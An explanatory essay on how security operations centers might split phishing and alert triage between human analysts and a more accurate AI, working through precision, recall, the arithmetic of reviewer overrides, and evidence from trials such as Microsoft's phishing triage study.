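# Dividing defensive work between people and an AI that outperforms them

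## What work do defenders review, and what are the alternatives to reviewing all of it?

People who defend computer systems spend much of their day deciding which reports and alerts point to attacks. Employees report emails that look like fraud, and monitoring software flags odd logins and unfamiliar programs, but most of these are not attacks. AI models can now make these decisions too, and on some of these tasks a model working alone makes fewer mistakes than the same model with a person checking each answer. An organization that adopts such a model has to choose which cases the AI decides, which cases a person decides, and how people will find out when the AI is wrong.

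In larger organizations, the sorting falls to a security operations center (SOC), the team that watches for attacks on the organization's systems and responds to them. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from an American nonprofit research company, notes that no two of the world's thousands of SOCs are organized the same way. Many, however, work in tiers. Tier 1 analysts triage alerts, either closing each one or escalating it to more senior colleagues. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody may look at a closed alert again, so wrongly closing one lets the attack continue.

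### One email, from inbox to verdict

Suppose Dana, who pays invoices at a manufacturing firm, gets an email that the firm's automatic filters have let through. It comes from a supplier the firm uses, says the supplier has changed banks, and links to a form asking for her company password. *A Case Study of Phishing Incident Response in an Educational Organization* (Althobaiti, Jenkins and Vaniea, 2021) traces what happens after phishing emails reach people at a large British university. Some recipients click, others report the message to a help desk, and the help desk passes it to the teams that run the mail servers and firewalls.

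Dana reports the email. The company in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) gave its employees a button for reporting emails, with a checkbox to say they had already followed the link, and an automated system analyzed every reported email in more detail. Her report then joins a queue at the SOC. Under Microsoft's playbook for phishing investigations, an analyst identifies the message from its headers, traces who else received it, checks whether anyone clicked or typed in a password, and looks for suspicious logins afterwards. If the email is malicious, the SOC deletes every copy, secures the affected accounts and blocks the sender.

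Much of this work is tedious. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, report on 14 months of fieldwork in a university SOC, where two doctoral students worked shifts as tier 1 analysts. The students spent much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to the next and only a small fraction of it making judgments. But those judgments can depend on facts that no security tool holds, such as whether a supplier has really changed banks, which somebody in purchasing may know. Albanese, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming*, argue that analysts routinely weigh this kind of local context and that conventional SOC software has trouble capturing it.

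Judging one email is also a smaller job than investigating the break-in that may follow, and an AI that sorts reports well may not be good at reconstructing a break-in. In *LEGION*, Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (2026) had AI agents investigate 74 types of attack inside simulated companies. The agents found 82 to 88 percent of the traces the attackers had left, but only 61 to 72 percent of the traces the agents listed belonged to the attack.

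### Counting the errors

Suppose the SOC receives 1,000 reports like Dana's in a month and 100 of them are malicious. The base rate, the share of incoming cases that are real threats, is then 10 percent. This is close to the rate Bono (2025) found in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, where 11.88 percent of a random sample of emails reported by Microsoft employees were malicious.

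An AI sorts the queue as follows:

| | Malicious (100) | Harmless (900) |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags as a threat (120) | 90 caught | 30 false positives |
| AI judges harmless (880) | 10 false negatives | 870 correctly cleared |

A false positive is a harmless case that the AI flags, and a false negative is a threat that it misses. Recall is the share of threats that the AI catches, here 90 out of 100, or 90 percent. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are threats, here 90 out of 120, or 75 percent. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here it is about 0.82, and it drops sharply if either precision or recall is low.

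Accuracy is a worse guide than F1. This AI is right on 960 of 1,000 reports, but a program that called every report harmless would be right on 900 and miss all 100 harmful ones. F1 also has a weakness, because it gives recall and precision equal weight and most defenders would not. In his experiment, Bono gave analysts four points for each malicious email they got right, but only one for each harmless email.

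Precision also depends heavily on the base rate, so published scores are easy to misread. Malik, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *JEV vs. LLMs*, tested four AI systems on 1,500 emails, about half of them phishing. The top scorer, a low-cost decision model called Jev 1.13, had a recall of 98 percent and a precision of 71 percent. On the invented queue, with the same error rate for each kind of email, it would catch 98 threats but raise about 343 false alarms, reducing its precision to 22 percent. Jev's results don't show what the leading models can do, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector.

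Most systems also attach a confidence score to each answer. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the answer is right. If a calibrated AI judges 200 of the reports harmless with 95 percent confidence, about 190 of them are harmless and about 10 are malicious. Malik and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. The first, the Brier score, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of phishing and y is 1 for a phishing email and 0 for a legitimate one. For the second, expected calibration error, they sorted the emails into ten bands by stated probability and averaged the gaps between each band's average stated probability and its actual share of phishing, weighting each band by its size. Even Jev, the best calibrated of the four, had an average gap of 16 percentage points. An organization that lets its AI close every case above some confidence level is relying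 on that gap being small.

### Why people reviewed everything

In full review, a reviewer looks at every AI output. A reviewer is a person who decides a case or approves the AI's decision before it takes effect. The reviewer can accept the AI's answer or override it by replacing it with another.

Reviewing everything became the default because detection software produced mostly false alarms, so nobody could let it act alone, and because somebody had to answer for the outcome. Banstola and colleagues state that a human analyst in a security operations center must close the ticket and bear the responsibility, regardless of the AI's output.

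Full review can work well enough while staff keep up. In that same university SOC, an AI assistant gathered the evidence and drafted the report, and the analysts made the decision. They reused its output in more than 90 percent of cases, and its heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50 percent of their time on each ticket. The study doesn't show how much of that reuse was due to good drafts and how much to quick approval, because the researchers observed ordinary work rather than running a controlled experiment.

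The number of reports is an obvious strain on defenders. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations* cites Microsoft's figure that an analyst can need up to 30 minutes to confirm that a reported email is harmless. At that pace, the 900 harmless reports in the invented queue would take 450 hours a month, nearly three full-time jobs. The 30-minute figure is an upper limit, and it comes from a company that sells a product to reduce this work. Reports also arrive in bursts. Althobaiti and colleagues saw large phishing campaigns swamp the help desk just when speed mattered, since a phishing email can do damage within minutes of reaching an inbox.

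Tsegai and colleagues describe security analysts who face tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are confirmed break-ins. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, cite a global survey in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67 percent of them. If those figures are anywhere near typical, teams with a policy of reviewing every alert mostly don't follow it. Because real break-ins are so rare, analysts also tire of applying the same procedure to one false alarm after another, and Albanese and colleagues connect this repetition to burnout.

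Another problem arises when the AI is more accurate than the reviewer but the reviewer has the final say. Bono's unaided analysts had an average recall of 0.79 and an average precision of 0.42. At those rates, they would catch 79 threats in the invented queue and raise about 109 false alarms, while the AI would catch 90 and raise 30 false alarms.

*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) gives a simple model of alert review. The AI flags a share D of all attacks. A reviewer reads a fraction r of the flagged alerts and correctly confirms 90 percent of the real attacks among them, while the unread alerts take effect as they stand. The share of attacks stopped is D × (0.9r + 1 − r). With D at 0.984, raising r from 12 percent to 100 percent lowers the share stopped from 0.971 to 0.885. The false alarm rate also falls, from 0.126 to 0.007, because the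 reviewer wrongly confirms only 5 percent of the false alarms. On the invented queue, the same reviewer reading every alert would cut the 30 false positives to one or two and the 90 caught threats to 81.

The numbers are illustrative, and the model is biased against full review in one respect, because its reviewer can only remove the AI's flags and never catches a threat that the AI missed. Under full review, the reviewer also reads the 880 reports that the AI judged harmless and might find some of the ten threats among them. The argument therefore depends on whether reviewers recover more threats than they wrongly dismiss, which only experiments can settle.

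The AI may not be the stronger judge, either. Tsegai and colleagues ran one underlying model through five common ways of organizing an AI agent, and it missed between 40.4 and 70.2 percent of attack alerts. They also built a sixth design, in which separate agents challenged each proposed verdict. With that design, the same model missed 3.1 percent of attack alerts and sent 18.4 percent of all alerts to analysts. Whether an AI is more accurate than the reviewer depends on the whole system and the kind of case, so an organization has to measure accuracy on its own cases.

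### Three other ways to divide the work

Suppose the AI gets Dana's email wrong. Criminals have taken over the supplier's real mailbox, so the sender looks legitimate, and the AI judges the message harmless with 95 percent confidence. Under full review, a reviewer reads that verdict and either calls purchasing or agrees with the AI.

Under AI-first triage, the AI sorts all the cases, settles some alone and sends the rest to people. Microsoft sells a triage agent that works this way. It resolves the alerts it judges to be false alarms and leaves the malicious ones open for an analyst. Dana's email therefore becomes a closed case, one that the AI has judged harmless and settled without a reviewer. The remaining safeguard is an auditor, a person who checks a sample of the closed cases. If the auditor draws 50 of the 880 closed cases at random, the chance that Dana's email is among them is about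 6 percent.

Deferral means handing a case from the AI to a person under a stated or learned rule. A stated rule might use a confidence level, sending anything below 99 percent to an analyst, or a topic, such as every email about a change of bank details. A learned rule is meant to predict which cases the person is more likely to get right than the AI. Any of these rules could send Dana's email to someone who phones purchasing, but people would also have to review every other case the rule selects. Analysts would have to read all 200 reports that the AI judged with 95 percent confidence to reach the ten missed threats among them. Deferral and AI-first triage overlap in practice, since triage needs some rule for what to send on. But a deferral rule can also let the AI settle a clearly malicious email alone and pass a doubtful "harmless" verdict to a person.

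A second-opinion protocol is a fixed procedure for collecting separate judgments on a case and settling disagreements. Suppose the analyst examines Dana's email without seeing the AI's answer and finds the change of bank suspicious, but the AI has judged it harmless. The protocol then settles the disagreement by a set rule, perhaps by having a senior analyst decide or by adopting the more cautious answer. This approach is attractive because it keeps the analyst's judgment independent. But somebody still has to examine every case that enters the protocol, so it saves no labor unless the SOC reserves it for a small part of the queue.

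Teams outside the SOC have similar review queues. Content moderators decide which reported posts break a platform's rules, and AI companies screen conversations for people trying to misuse their models, for instance to write malware. In both settings, harmless cases far outnumber harmful ones, and some of the people behind the harmful ones adapt to what the screening catches.

### What the evidence has to answer

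An organization deciding whether to switch from full review to the design needs to know which is more accurate. This requires comparing recall and precision separately, because a design can improve one by making the other worse.

The next test is whether the design is more accurate than the AI alone. A design can be more accurate than full review and still fail this test. Suppose that, with false positives equal throughout, full review catches 81 of the 100 threats, a new design catches 86 and the AI alone catches 90. The new design is an improvement, but involving people still means missing four more threats a month than the AI would miss alone. Researchers call it complementarity when a human and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. Without complementarity, the case for keeping people in the process has to rest on something other than accuracy.

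Meaningful oversight requires people with the information, skill, time and authority to detect and correct errors. A good score on last month's queue does not establish that they have any of these. Attackers change their methods, and if the AI's recall fell from 90 percent to 60 as a result, analysts who saw only the flagged cases could keep calculating its precision every week without noticing, because the missed threats would all be among the closed cases.

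## When does a human reviewer make a stronger model's decisions worse?

A reviewer affects accuracy only by overriding the AI, which corrects the answer if the AI was wrong and spoils it if the AI was right. As an AI improves, it leaves fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil. A reviewer who improves a weak model's decisions can therefore make a stronger model's decisions worse.

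### The override arithmetic

Suppose the AI is right with probability a, and the reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and spoils a share w of its right answers. Corrections add (1 − a)c to accuracy and spoiled answers subtract aw, so accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − aw

This is positive only if w is below c(1 − a)/a. If an AI is right on 950 of 1,000 cases and a reviewer catches half of its 50 errors, the reviewer corrects 25 cases. If the reviewer also overturns more than 25 of the 950 right answers, or about 2.6 percent, accuracy is lower than it would be without review. The table gives the largest share of right answers that a reviewer can overturn before accuracy falls.

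| AI accuracy | Reviewer corrects 25% of errors | Reviewer corrects 50% | Reviewer corrects 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8.3% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| 90% | 2.8% | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| 95% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

A reviewer who corrects half of an AI's errors but changes 5 percent of its right answers to wrong ones adds almost 9 percentage points to the accuracy of an AI that is right 75 percent of the time. The same reviewer lowers the accuracy of an AI that is right 95 percent of the time by more than 2 points.

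Even a competent analyst may not easily stay under these limits. Suppose an analyst working alone is right on 85 percent of cases, the AI is right on 95 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. If there are only two possible answers, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. The AI is right and the analyst wrong in 0.95 × 0.15, or 14.25 percent of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.85, or 4.25 percent. The analyst is therefore right in only 23 percent of the disagreements, and overriding the AI every time would lower accuracy to the analyst's own 85 percent. To help, the analyst has to override only in cases where they know something the AI doesn't. An analyst who has phoned purchasing about Dana's email has that kind of knowledge, but one who just finds the email a bit odd probably doesn't.

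It is also generous to assume that the reviewer's and the AI's mistakes are unrelated. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives the conditions under which a human and an AI together outperform either alone. These conditions depend on how accurate each side is and how their errors correlate. On real forecasting problems, current models did not naturally meet them, and prompting the models to make different errors from people had little effect. In Dana's case, the email comes from the supplier's real mailbox, which could reassure an analyst for the same reason that it misled the AI.

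The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which is a weakness for defenders. If a reviewer of the invented queue finds 5 of the AI's 10 missed threats but wrongly flags 15 harmless emails, accuracy falls by one percentage point. Bono's phishing trial weighted malicious emails four to one, and under that scoring the same reviewer gains 20 points and loses 15. A SOC should therefore work out c and w separately for threats and for harmless cases, and decide how many false alarms it would accept to catch one threat.

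### What happens on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on whether people stay under the limit. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone and how well the two performed together. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as in full review.

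The results are given as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. People with AI help scored 0.64 higher than people alone. But the combination scored 0.23 lower than whichever of the two was better alone, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39. On tasks where people chose among fixed options, as in triage, the shortfall was 0.27.

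The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people outperformed the AI, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 where the AI outperformed people. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent and the combination 69 percent. In identifying birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the combination 90 percent. To gain 17 points out of a possible 27 over the AI alone, participants in the bird task must have corrected at least 63 percent of its errors.

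Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but part of the pattern is simple arithmetic, because when a person and an AI disagree, the weaker of the two is usually wrong.

These experiments are dated because they mostly tested older kinds of AI. The shortfall may already have been shrinking in the later ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

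In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI and again found a shortfall. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI help beat people alone by 0.53. They fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 with outlying experiments removed. The evidence for this shortfall is much thinner, because only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone. The agents may also have made mistakes that the researchers' small checks didn't catch. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but that division wasn't randomly assigned across the studies, so it may not be the cause.

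An average doesn't determine the result in every case, and there are counterexamples. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o was more accurate than the average participant, but people working with it did better than it did alone. The paper attributes the gain to skills such as drawing information out of the AI and checking it for errors. A reviewer who gets a finished verdict and a button to accept it has less opportunity to use those skills. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found mixed results. In studies that tested clinicians alone, a language model alone and the two together, clinicians with the model did not consistently outperform the model alone.

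*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) poses a more direct challenge. It re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and finds that only 10 included conditions where participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical participant did about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no way of learning when the AI was wrong. The human–AI combination beat the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.12 with feedback, and fell short by 0.17 without it. When the AI explained its answers, the combination was ahead by 0.30 with feedback and behind by 0.31 without it.

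The evidence for this is tentative, because no study varied feedback at random and the overall averages with and without feedback could each be zero. But if Berger and colleagues are right, it's not very reassuring for a SOC, where analysts get years of practice but seldom learn how a case turned out, especially when they dismissed it and nobody looked again. In that respect, the analysts' work is closer to the experiments without feedback.

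### Over-reliance, under-reliance and reduced effort

Over-reliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, which lowers c. Under-reliance means rejecting the AI's answer when it is right, which raises w. Reduced effort means examining cases less carefully because the AI is there, which can make either problem worse.

Over-reliance, the usual worry about human review, can't by itself make the combination less accurate than the AI, because a reviewer who accepts every answer leaves accuracy at exactly a. Such a reviewer wastes a salary and is a poor safeguard, but accuracy falls below a only when reviewers change correct answers to wrong ones.

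The best evidence on under-reliance comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first issued in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays. The radiologists saw each image alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers scored their readings against the pooled opinion of five experienced specialists. The AI, published in 2019, was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists.

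On average, seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate, although their estimates moved about 18 percent closer to the AI's. This shift improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain, and the two effects canceled out. The radiologists also took 4 percent longer with the AI, so they weren't putting in less effort.

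Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although they and the AI were looking at the same X-ray. The researchers show that the first error alone would still leave radiologists better off with the AI than without it, but the second can make the AI's help harmful.

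The same mistake could easily happen with Dana's email. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking the email is equally likely to be harmless or malicious, and the supplier's genuine address then makes it four times as likely to be harmless as malicious. The analyst should now put the chance that it is harmless at 80 percent. The AI then calls it harmless because of the same address, which gives the analyst no new information. If the analyst counts this as separate evidence of equal strength, the odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1, and the chance rises to 94 percent.

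The radiologists could still contribute, because they had access to the clinical history and the AI didn't. The history brought their estimates 4 percent closer to the specialists' view. A statistically ideal combination of human and AI would also have slightly beaten the AI alone, scoring 0.88 against 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But radiologists combined the information badly, so the best arrangement assigned most cases to either the AI or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's answer. Local knowledge in a SOC resembles the clinical history, so a similar effect probably occurs there. Its size may differ, since the AI in the study was old and the radiologists were highly trained.

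*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) reports an experiment with recruiters and starts from a simple model of how much effort people put into checking. In the model, checking a case takes effort, so people check only when the AI's signal leaves enough doubt to make it worthwhile. A more accurate AI leaves less doubt, so people check less, and the person and AI together can make more mistakes.

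To test this, he hired 181 recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants each, using real people's scores from an international skills survey as the right answers. He randomly gave recruiters no AI, an AI that was right about 75 percent of the time, one right about 85 percent of the time, or a perfect one, and told them how accurate their AI was. Recruiters with the 85 percent AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75 percent AI, and their judgments were less accurate. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that included the recruiters' confidence, but not on the decision to interview or reject.

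The accuracy figures from this experiment suggest that recruiters overrode the more accurate of two AIs too often, even while working less, though people often cite the experiment as a warning about over-reliance. According to Collins (2024), a critical reading of the results in *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters scored about 72.3 percent without AI, 75.4 percent with an AI that was 75 percent accurate, and 74.4 percent with one that was 85 percent accurate. With the better AI, they scored more than 10 points below what they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. To lose that much accuracy, they must have replaced at least one in eight of its right answers with wrong ones.

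Collins also doubts that the gap between the two AI groups would replicate. The instructions gave the better AI a warmer description as well as a higher number, and the result only just reached significance. I would put more weight on the overrides than on that gap. The overrides may apply less to analysts, though, because an analyst can often find out things the AI can't, while a résumé gives a recruiter little information about someone's mathematics that the AI lacks.

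Reviewers also have less incentive to check carefully as models improve. In the invented queue, a reviewer would read an average of 88 reports that the AI judged harmless to find one missed threat. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes work by Gérard Cachon, a professor of operations, who argues that employers have to pay more to motivate careful inspection as errors become rarer.

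### Evidence from security work

Two studies come closer to defenders' work, and they seem to point in opposite directions. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) examines a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest, in which teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems or solve related puzzles to recover hidden text, the flag. Of the 95 contestants, 41 joined the study and had access to a chat assistant running Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers also gave the same 17 new puzzles to autonomous agents built on those models.

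The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and used less than $100 in model fees. The researchers concluded that the people using the assistant often limited its performance by writing poor prompts and leaving out context it needed. Contestants with more experience using AI succeeded in 62 percent of their tasks with the assistant, compared with 27 percent for those with little.

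Contestants rejected fewer than 1 percent of the commands that the assistant suggested, so bad overrides were not the problem. They typically returned a command's output within 23 seconds, and the puzzles' author, who read some of the logs, thought they were mostly passing text between the AI and the computer without assessing the steps themselves. The override formula assumes that the AI is equally accurate with or without a person involved, but these contestants lowered its accuracy before there was any answer to review. An analyst who has to describe an alert to a chatbot could also lower its accuracy this way, unlike one who reviews a verdict that the AI reached from the raw data.

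We can't tell from the contest how much of the gap was due to people, because the agents also had different tools. With the same Claude model, the four agent designs solved between 3 and 12 of the 17 puzzles, so software design made a large difference even without people involved. Most of the participants were undergraduates, and 17 of the 41 had never entered such a contest. The task also differs from defense because a correct flag proves that a puzzle is solved, whereas analysts get no such proof and have to pick out rare threats among many harmless cases.

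People did help in one part of the study. After the agent had failed on five puzzles, its developers gave it occasional hints, such as telling it to stop trying to run a program that needed a screen and to examine the code instead. It then solved two of the five and reached 5,700 points, enough for first place. Tang and colleagues take this as support for letting an agent do most of the work while an expert guides it. But the developers stepped in only on puzzles the agent had already failed, so they could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. A SOC rarely knows in advance which of its AI's verdicts are wrong, so its reviewers could overturn correct ones.

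The more favorable result comes from *Beyond the Hype* (2025), a study by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit industry group. The study randomly assigned 148 security professionals to investigate two simulated alerts, one for unauthorized access to cloud storage and one for a series of failed logins, with either an AI tool from the company Dropzone AI or conventional tools. The assisted group finished 45 to 61 percent faster, and its accuracy, judged against model answers written by experts, was 22 to 29 percentage points higher. Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents* reports accuracy of 97 percent with the tool and 68 percent without it for one alert, and 85 percent and 63 percent for the other.

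Dropzone had a commercial interest in the result. It says on its own page that it commissioned the study, while the Cloud Security Alliance describes it as a corporate member that supports the project and has no influence on the content. Random assignment is a strength, and the pooled experiments would lead one to expect gains over unaided analysts, but two simulated alerts are a narrow test.

The study also had no group in which the AI worked alone, although Dropzone sells its product as an agent that can investigate autonomously. On the alert where assisted analysts scored 97 percent, the analysts raised the score by 7 points if the agent alone would have scored 90, but lowered it by 2 if it would have scored 99. The published results are consistent with either possibility, so they support giving analysts the tool but can't show whether analysts should review every answer it gives.

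A SOC can make the missing comparison on its own cases. It has to save the AI's answer before a reviewer sees it, then have someone other than the reviewer determine the correct answers for a sample that includes both accepted and overridden cases. The sample has to be large, because an AI that is right 95 percent of the time makes only about 50 errors in 1,000 cases. If reviewers corrected 25 of those 50, the estimate of c would be 50 percent, give or take 14 percentage points.

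## How does AI-first triage work, and how did it do on phishing reports?

AI-first triage limits the damage from bad overrides by showing reviewers fewer cases. In the invented queue, a reviewer who never opens the 880 reports that the AI judged harmless can't turn any of the 870 correct verdicts into false alarms, but also can't catch the ten threats the AI missed. Microsoft has run a randomized trial of this tradeoff on reported emails, using the triage agent it sells.

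### The routes a case can take

The AI starts by scoring or labeling every case. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system at Sophos, which monitors other organizations' networks. It estimates how likely an analyst is to open an investigation into an alert, mostly from how analysts have treated alerts of the same type on the same customer's network. The agent Microsoft sells uses a language model instead. When an employee reports an email, the agent reads the message, opens its links and attachments in a safe environment and checks them against known threats. It then labels the email a real threat or a false alarm and writes an explanation.

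The Sophos system then closes the alerts whose probability falls below a chosen threshold, and Microsoft's agent closes every report it labels a false alarm. The remaining cases go to reviewers, most urgent first. Sophos analysts see a threat score out of 10 for each alert and the factors that contributed most to it.

An organization can also let the AI act alone on the clearest threats, such as by deleting an email or disabling an account before anyone reviews it. Microsoft's agent does not do this. Aljumaily and colleagues assume in their model that automatic action always works, but acknowledge that it could fail or that an attacker could exploit it. For example, an attacker who knew what makes the AI disable an account could use that to lock employees out.

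| Route | Errors people can still correct | Errors likely to stand |
|---|---|---|
| AI closes the case | Missed threats, but only if an auditor samples the case or a later alert exposes the attack | Most missed threats |
| Reviewer decides a flagged case | The AI's false alarms | Real threats that the reviewer dismisses, and false alarms that the reviewer confirms |
| AI acts alone on a clear threat | False alarms, after the damage, if the affected employee complains | False alarms that nobody complains about |

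Final recall can't exceed the share of threats the AI catches. If that share is σ and reviewers confirm a share α of those threats, final recall is σ × α, so reviewers can improve accuracy only by rejecting false alarms.

Tsegai and colleagues measure workload and the safety of closed cases separately. Investigation load is the share of all cases that go to analysts, which is 12 percent in the invented queue. Negative predictive value is the share of closed cases that are harmless, here 870 out of 880, or 98.9 percent. Like accuracy, this measure looks good whenever threats are rare, even if the AI misses most of them.

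An analyst can change the classification of Dana's email only after finding it among the 880. Microsoft's agent can then store the analyst's explanation as a lesson for similar emails. If Dana typed in her password, a strange login might set off another alert, but a payment to the wrong bank account might not.

### Microsoft's trial

Bono, who works for Microsoft, recruited 167 security analysts from outside the company and had each sort a queue of 25 emails into malicious and non-malicious. The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders had judged 11 of the 93 malicious.

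He randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. The 52 in the Control group saw their emails in random order, with no mention of AI. The 56 in the Aware group saw the agent's verdict and explanation for each email, with the flagged emails first. The 59 in the Blind group got the same order as the Aware group but didn't know that an AI had set it. Everyone had a folder of evidence for each email, including screenshots, links and attachments, and nobody could change an answer after giving it. Analysts who made an honest effort earned at least $35, and the top 30 percent on speed and accuracy combined earned more, up to $85.

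The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, which left no mistakes for the analysts to catch, so Bono planted some. To create a missed threat, he took a malicious email, changed the agent's verdict to harmless and attached the explanation from a similar harmless email. For example, an email impersonating Microsoft 365 came with the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. He created false alarms in much the same way.

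Each queue contained one planted miss, one planted false alarm, and four malicious and 19 harmless emails with correct verdicts. The agent therefore caught four of the five threats in each queue (80 percent recall), and four of its five flags were right (80 percent precision). Bono says this is close to what Microsoft has measured internally on large random samples. He told the Aware group that the agent's malicious verdicts were right about 80 percent of the time and its harmless verdicts about 95 percent.

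The commercial agent follows what Bono calls the resolve-benign rule, under which analysts see only the emails the agent flags. No group in the trial worked this way. The Aware group judged all 25 emails, and Bono then combined their answers on the flagged emails with the agent's answers on the rest.

Under this rule, and with the real sample's mix of emails, the Aware group found 6.5 times as many threats per minute of analyst time as the Control group. Its F1 score was 0.93, compared with 0.53 for the Control group. To see how much of the productivity gain came from the rule, Bono applied it to the answers of the Blind group, which had never seen a verdict. The rule accounted for 83 percent of the gain, and the agent's verdicts and explanations accounted for the other 17 percent.

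Most of the gain comes from analysts reading fewer emails. In 100 reports with the real sample's mix, about 12 are malicious. Unaided analysts read all 100 and find about nine of the malicious ones, while analysts under the rule read about 12 and find about ten, which is roughly nine times as many threats per email read. The gain per minute is smaller because the Aware group spent 53 percent longer on malicious emails than the Control group. It also shrinks as threats become more common, because there are fewer harmless emails to skip. With 20 percent of emails malicious and the agent at 80 percent precision and recall, the multiple was 3.1.

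A Microsoft employee wrote the study, though Microsoft (2026) calls the research independent in a post for customers. Microsoft also says there that analysts with the agent "identified 6.5 times more malicious emails", which is impossible because the Control group already caught 79 percent of the threats. Threats per analyst minute goes up whenever a design uses fewer minutes, and it doesn't show whether the remaining minutes improved the verdicts.

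### The agent with and without analysts

Bono compares analysts who had the agent with analysts who didn't. He doesn't include the agent working alone, but his figures are enough to add that comparison.

On the real sample, the agent alone had an F1 of 1.00. The analysts confirmed only 88 percent of its correct malicious verdicts, which lowered recall to 0.88 and F1 to 0.93. The agent had raised no false alarms, so precision stayed at 1.00 and the analysts had no mistakes to correct that could make up for the threats they dismissed.

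The scenario with 80 percent precision and recall gives them that opportunity. Suppose there are 100 threats:

1. The agent catches 80 threats and raises 20 false alarms, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80.
2. The analysts confirm 88 percent of the 80 threats, or about 70. Recall falls to 0.70.
3. They also confirm 54 percent of the 20 false alarms, or about 11, and reject the other nine.
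4. About 70 of the 81 confirmed flags are real threats, so precision rises to 0.87.
5. F1 is 2 × 0.87 × 0.70 / (0.87 + 0.70), or about 0.78.

Bono reports a precision of 0.88, a recall of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.77. The small differences probably arise because he averaged the analysts' individual scores.

The analysts removed about nine false alarms and lost about ten threats. That's a bad trade unless a false alarm costs more than a missed threat, and the trial's scoring weighted threats four to one. The break-even point is easy to work out. The analysts rejected 46 percent of false alarms and 12 percent of real threats, so if π is the agent's precision, checking its flags helps when

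0.46 × (1 − π) > 4 × 0.12 × π

This is true only if π is below about 0.49. At four to one, analysts like these would improve the result only if more than half of the agent's flags were wrong. The AI in the invented queue has a precision of 75 percent, well above that threshold. Analysts checking its 120 flags would remove about 14 of the 30 false alarms but also dismiss about 11 of the 90 threats.

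*SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of security investigations, suggests a similar trade-off outside phishing. An agent working alone missed 14 of 475 real threats and raised 85 false alarms. According to the paper, typical analysts detect 85 to 90 percent of threats and reject 70 to 80 percent of false alarms, but these rates come from general operational data, not from the same cases. If analysts checked the agent's flags at those rates, they would reject 60 to 68 of the false alarms but also dismiss 46 to 69 of the 461 threats the agent had caught.

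The trial doesn't establish that analysts should stop looking at flagged emails, because reviewers also do work it didn't measure, such as finding out who clicked and securing their accounts. An organization could keep people for that work without asking them to approve the AI's verdict first.

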